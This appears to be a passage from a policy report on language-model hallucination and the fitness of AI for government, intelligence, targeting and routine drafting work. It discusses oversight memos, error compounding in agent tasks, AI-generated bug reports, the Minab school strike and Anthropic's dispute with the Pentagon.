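Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticizes M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. OMB asks agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, so a long contract could run for years without the new terms. The Federation of American Scientists argues that because the government uses AI in such high-risk settings, it must show that it can govern these systems effectively.

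The national security rules have drawn similar complaints. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to civil liberties and privacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more favorable and calls the memorandum's standard precise, but adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". For hallucination, that would mean a test with a published method, run independently.

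Officials more often complain of delay. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. NSPM-11 makes much the same complaint about earlier administrations. The complaint has some merit, since approving the State Department's chatbot for sensitive data took a year. Delay also creates a security risk, because staff who have no approved chatbot may paste documents into a personal account.

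But the evidence of delay concerns security reviews and purchasing. Barbaccia did not blame accuracy testing, which M-25-21 requires for only some uses. The requirement is not new either. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found M-25-21's guidance similar to that of the Biden-era memo it replaced. Dropping the tests would therefore save little time. During the months a department waits for security approval, it could have specialists mark a few hundred of the chatbot's answers, which would hardly delay the launch.

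## Suitability for intelligence, military and security work

A department that has marked a few hundred of its chatbot's answers has an error rate, but it still has to decide which tasks that rate is good enough for. One wrong answer in a hundred would be acceptable for travel forms and disastrous for air strikes. Four questions help to sort the tasks:

- How cheaply can someone check an answer?
- Can anyone undo the effects of an error?
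- How much time is there before somebody acts on the answer?
- How sensitive is the data?

The risk from hallucination depends on how easily an answer can be checked, whether an error can be undone, and how much time is available, taken together. The risk of a permanent error is tolerable if the answer is easy to check and there is time to do so. A difficult check may be unnecessary if a mistake would do little harm and would be noticed anyway. The least suitable tasks are those where errors are permanent and nobody can check the answer properly before acting on it.

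Sensitivity bears on data leakage. It mostly determines which network the model must run on and who may use it.

| Work | Cost of checking | Can errors be undone? | Time available | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Low if a test can trigger the flaw | Usually | Hours or days | Low for public code, high for government systems |
| Intelligence analysis | High, because someone must read the sources | Only until somebody acts | Minutes to months | Often secret or above |
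| Choosing targets | Low for a fixed building, high for a moving vehicle | No | Seconds to years | Usually secret or above |
| Routine drafting | Low if the user knows the facts | Usually | Hours or days | Mostly unclassified, some CUI |

### Long chains of steps

Checking matters more as tasks get longer. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job, each one depending on the last. If every step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that fifty in a row are right is

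0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so the agent fails about two times in five. Over 200 steps it succeeds only 13 per cent of the time. To succeed 95 per cent of the time over fifty steps, it would need to be about 99.9 per cent reliable at each one.

Catching errors during the job can achieve the same result without a better model. Suppose a test after every step finds nine errors in ten, and the agent then redoes those steps correctly. Only 0.1 per cent of steps would leave an error, and the whole job would succeed 95 per cent of the time. A single equally good check at the end would be much less efficient, because someone would have to redo the 36 or so jobs in every 100 that it rejected. About four faulty jobs in every 100 would still get through. The check would also come too late if the agent had already sent an email or deleted a file at step 12.

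The calculation somewhat overstates how often jobs fail, because real errors tend to cluster in the hardest jobs, leaving more of the others error-free, and many small mistakes do not affect the result. But it helps explain why agents do well at programming, where they can run the program after each change and see whether it still works.

### Security flaws in software

The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay a bounty to anyone who reported a real security flaw. It ended the payments in January 2026 because of the volume of worthless reports, or "slop", according to LWN, a news site about free software. People had generated many of these reports with AI in the hope of a reward. One from May 2025 described an attack on a function that did not exist.

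Such reports take very little effort to produce and much more to reject. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5 per cent of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities, and that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. A report generated in a minute could therefore take an hour and a half of the team's combined working time.

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. Asking reporters on a form to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. According to a Swedish trade site quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg blames the people who submit the reports more than the software, and knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to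 corrections.

The number of real discoveries rose sharply during 2026. In October alone, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The models had improved since the worst of curl's trouble, but a model that finds real flaws can still report false ones. These errors are tolerable in software security because a test can often show whether a reported flaw is real.

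A person who reports a memory error typically supplies an input that is supposed to trigger it. A maintainer runs the program on that input while a second program checks for illegal uses of memory. If the error is real, the second program stops the run and prints the line of code responsible. If the report names an invented function, the test will not compile. A project can refuse to read any report without a working test, which puts the work of checking back on the sender.

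The method has limits. A successful test shows that a flaw exists but not that it is serious. Stenberg complained that people label every report critical in the hope of a larger payment. Some flaws do not crash anything, such as a rule that lets the wrong employee open a file. A test can also fail only because the maintainer's computer has different settings.

Repairing software flaws still takes human effort. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. A critical review by the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

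The main complication for a government is that the findings are sensitive. A list of unrepaired flaws in a missile system would be extremely useful to an enemy, so the model that compiles it has to run on a network approved for that system's classification level. Mistaken repairs are usually reversible, although updates to some military systems, such as submarines, are harder to withdraw. Using the same skills to attack a foreign network is much riskier, because the attackers cannot fully rehearse the attack and the damage may spread.

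### Intelligence analysis

Analysts cannot test a statement the way programmers can test code by running it. A statement that a minister will resign in March can be grammatical, plausible and correctly formatted, and still have no source. US analysts instead follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. Among other things, it requires them to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations.

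The sourcing standard is difficult for a language model to meet. ICD 203 mentions a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that someone is deceiving the collector. A model cannot reliably name the source of a fact it learned in training. Retrieval is better because it can attach the original report, but the report may describe the source only as "a contact in the ministry". If the model adds that the contact is well placed, it has invented an assessment of the source, and a reader may give that more weight than an invented date.

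Models also mix in facts from their training. This can be harmless in an ordinary summary, but in an intelligence report it means readers can't tell which sentences rest on secret reporting and which rest on old web pages.

For uncertainty, ICD 203 gives analysts a fixed vocabulary:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
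| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A chatbot that changes "likely" to "very likely" to make a sentence more forceful raises the stated probability from perhaps two in three to nearly nine in ten. Software can easily catch this by comparing the terms in the summary with those in the original. The word "may" in the invented embassy cable is harder to check because it is not on the ICD 203 scale. If an analyst tells the chatbot to rewrite the cable in ICD 203 language, it has to pick one of the scale's seven terms, which adds a probability the embassy never gave.

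A department should not assume that events a model calls "likely" happen 55 to 80 per cent of the time, but it could test this. David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports with what happened in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The human analysts were well calibrated, and their main error was underconfidence. The same test would work on a model if the forecasts concerned events after its training data ends. Otherwise, the model might reproduce outcomes from that data.

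Published trials with analysts and officers are much less informative. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes an Air Force team whose prototype summarised incoming mission reports for commanders, a job that takes several people weeks by hand. It also mentions experiments at Marine Corps University, where language models helped with planning but needed human oversight because they hallucinated and showed bias. Thousands of analysts across all 18 US intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open-source material. None of these accounts includes an error rate, and no public test appears to score a model's reports against ICD 203.

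Until such tests exist, models are safest in jobs where the analyst will read the source anyway, such as searching thousands of reports and suggesting which ones to open. A model can also criticise a finished draft, for example by proposing three other explanations for a troop movement, since the analyst can quickly reject any that are implausible. Asking the model for the assessment itself is riskier, because checking it means repeating most of the work, and a warning of an attack may leave no time for that. If a minister has already acted on a wrong assessment, withdrawing it will not undo the decision.

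### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the civilian death toll at 156, including 120 children, although other counts differ somewhat. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the system helped identify priority targets and choose the weapons.

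Many people immediately blamed AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so the public account depends on unnamed officials and leaked details. Most of it points to old data:

- The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the school building had once been part of the military base next to it. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.
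- The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with its own sources that the initial investigation pointed to the US military, and that an intelligence error was the probable cause.
- An analyst had noticed the change at the site and flagged it in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The note was missed because the systems involved did not exchange information.
- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

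The reports of a missed note and of ignored warnings can both be true, because the note was about this building and the warnings were apparently about the age of the data in general.

AI's role is much less certain. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected early speculation about AI. In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) relays that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline mentions only AI, not the other three causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

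These accounts do not necessarily conflict either. People can rely too heavily on software that works as intended, which is the usual pattern in automation bias. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time, but nobody has shown that Claude or any other model invented or distorted a fact about the school. If the database listed the building as a naval facility and a model repeated that, the output would have matched its source but been false, and preventing hallucination would not have prevented the error.

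Better data and a compulsory check could have prevented the strike. Because the target was a fixed building, a recent satellite image might have been enough. If the 2019 date is right, the military had nearly seven years to check. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures but did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Hickok similarly blames the Pentagon's target-selection process more than its use of AI.

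Speed is the clearest way AI could amplify such failures. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Unless they had checked targets in advance, twenty teams working around the clock would have had less than half an hour for each. By the end of the first month, the forces had struck 13,000 targets, so an error rate of one in a thousand would have meant 13 mistaken strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review what the system recommends.

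The warnings in the targeting platform evidently did not stop the strike, so another warning would probably not be enough. A stricter system could hold back a target until someone had recorded the date of a new image and signed for it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said in the same article that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore do not get them.

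A model can still be useful in targeting if its output can only delay or cancel a strike. Software that searches for signs of a school near each target may raise many false alarms, but each one only delays the strike while someone checks the target again. Letting a model approve the strike removes the last chance to catch an error before it becomes irreversible.

### Routine drafting

Routine drafting, such as filling in travel claims, can be held to a lower standard because mistakes are easy to catch and correct and the information is rarely secret. The finance office usually returns a claim with a wrong date for correction, and the person who made the trip can check the form from memory in a minute. A department can accept a model that makes a mistake in one form in twenty if correcting the forms takes less time than writing them.

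The Pentagon approached even this work cautiously at first. In 2023 it created Task Force Lima, partly to find low-risk uses, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. That October, the Space Force temporarily banned generative AI for official work over concerns about sensitive data. Three years later, Vincent reported, ChatGPT Mil was available across the department for unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

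Staff can also build custom versions of ChatGPT Mil for repeated tasks. This makes testing easier, because an office can run fifty old forms through the tool and compare the results with the originals. But a mistake in the set-up will appear in every form, so the office should test again whenever the form or the model changes.

Whether a task is routine depends partly on the person doing it. A logistics officer who asks for a summary of a familiar regulation will probably notice if a rule is missing, but a new colleague reading the same summary will not. Some ordinary-looking paperwork also has lasting effects. An invented sentence in a performance review can keep someone from being promoted years later, when nobody remembers who wrote it. Offices should hold reviews, legal notices and reports to Congress to a higher standard than travel forms.

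### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most public argument about what these models are fit for began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

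Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and attack targets without a person. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and supported using Claude for intelligence analysis. The company objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds.

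The claim about weapons fits the evidence on hallucination and on long chains of steps, and a company that turns down military work because its product is not good enough is arguing against its commercial interest. But the statement includes no error rate and does not define an acceptable one, so outsiders cannot tell when the objection would no longer apply. Although published accuracy scores rose a great deal during 2026, they come from tests of knowledge and office work, not weapons trials, so they do not settle whether the objection still holds.

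The Pentagon's answer was mainly about authority. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. This is a serious argument, because elected governments are accountable for military decisions and a supplier usually knows less about an operation than the officers running it. A refusal in the middle of an operation can also be dangerous. However, a model can still be bad at a lawful task. The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the department, which therefore also has a duty to find out whether the model can do the job.

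On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The courts have since reached different conclusions:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported. That designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.
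- Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Both sides relied on the unpredictability of language models. Anthropic used it to argue against autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges suggested that it could justify excluding Anthropic, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the concern applies equally to the models replacing Claude.

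### Supporting roles and the human baseline

Some researchers would keep language models in supporting roles. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* recommends them for uses such as training and wargaming, and advises against letting them lead strategic decisions. This is a sensible starting point, but a model in a supporting role can still cause serious harm, even when a person formally makes the decision. The same article warns that even a summary could have catastrophic effects if it contained a hallucination and a senior commander relied on it.

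Others object that people made errors in this work long before language models. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. No AI was involved, and investigators blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. People also leak information. Chelsea Manning copied classified files without using a chatbot, and the officials who put protected documents into ChatGPT chose to do so. On this view, a model should be judged against the people who would otherwise do the job.

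That is the right test, but few such comparisons are public, and they give mixed results:

- Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They concern image recognition, not language models, and the software has probably changed since.
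- Several language models summarised news articles about as well as people did, in research cited by *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*. News articles are public and fairly simple, so the result may not carry over to secret reports.
- ChatGPT scored higher than practising lawyers in Vals AI's test of legal research.

A model that matches a person's error rate can still do more damage because it produces much more. An analyst who writes 50 summaries a week and gets 2 per cent wrong makes one mistake, while a model that writes 1,000 makes ten even if it gets only 1 per cent wrong. The model's mistakes may also be alike, so twenty analysts who use it may repeat the same misreading and appear to confirm one another.

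A fair comparison of analysts and models would give the same documents to analysts working alone, to the model alone, and to analysts using the model. Markers who did not know how each set of work was produced would count its serious errors and record the time taken. To measure leaks, testers could plant a restricted name in the files and count how often it reached someone who should not have it. No public test appears to have compared them in this way.

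The Pentagon may already have some evidence of how well Claude models perform this kind of work. It tests new Claude models with prompts that imitate real work and compares their output with that of other models and of people, according to evidence that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. Neither the scores nor the human results used for comparison are public.
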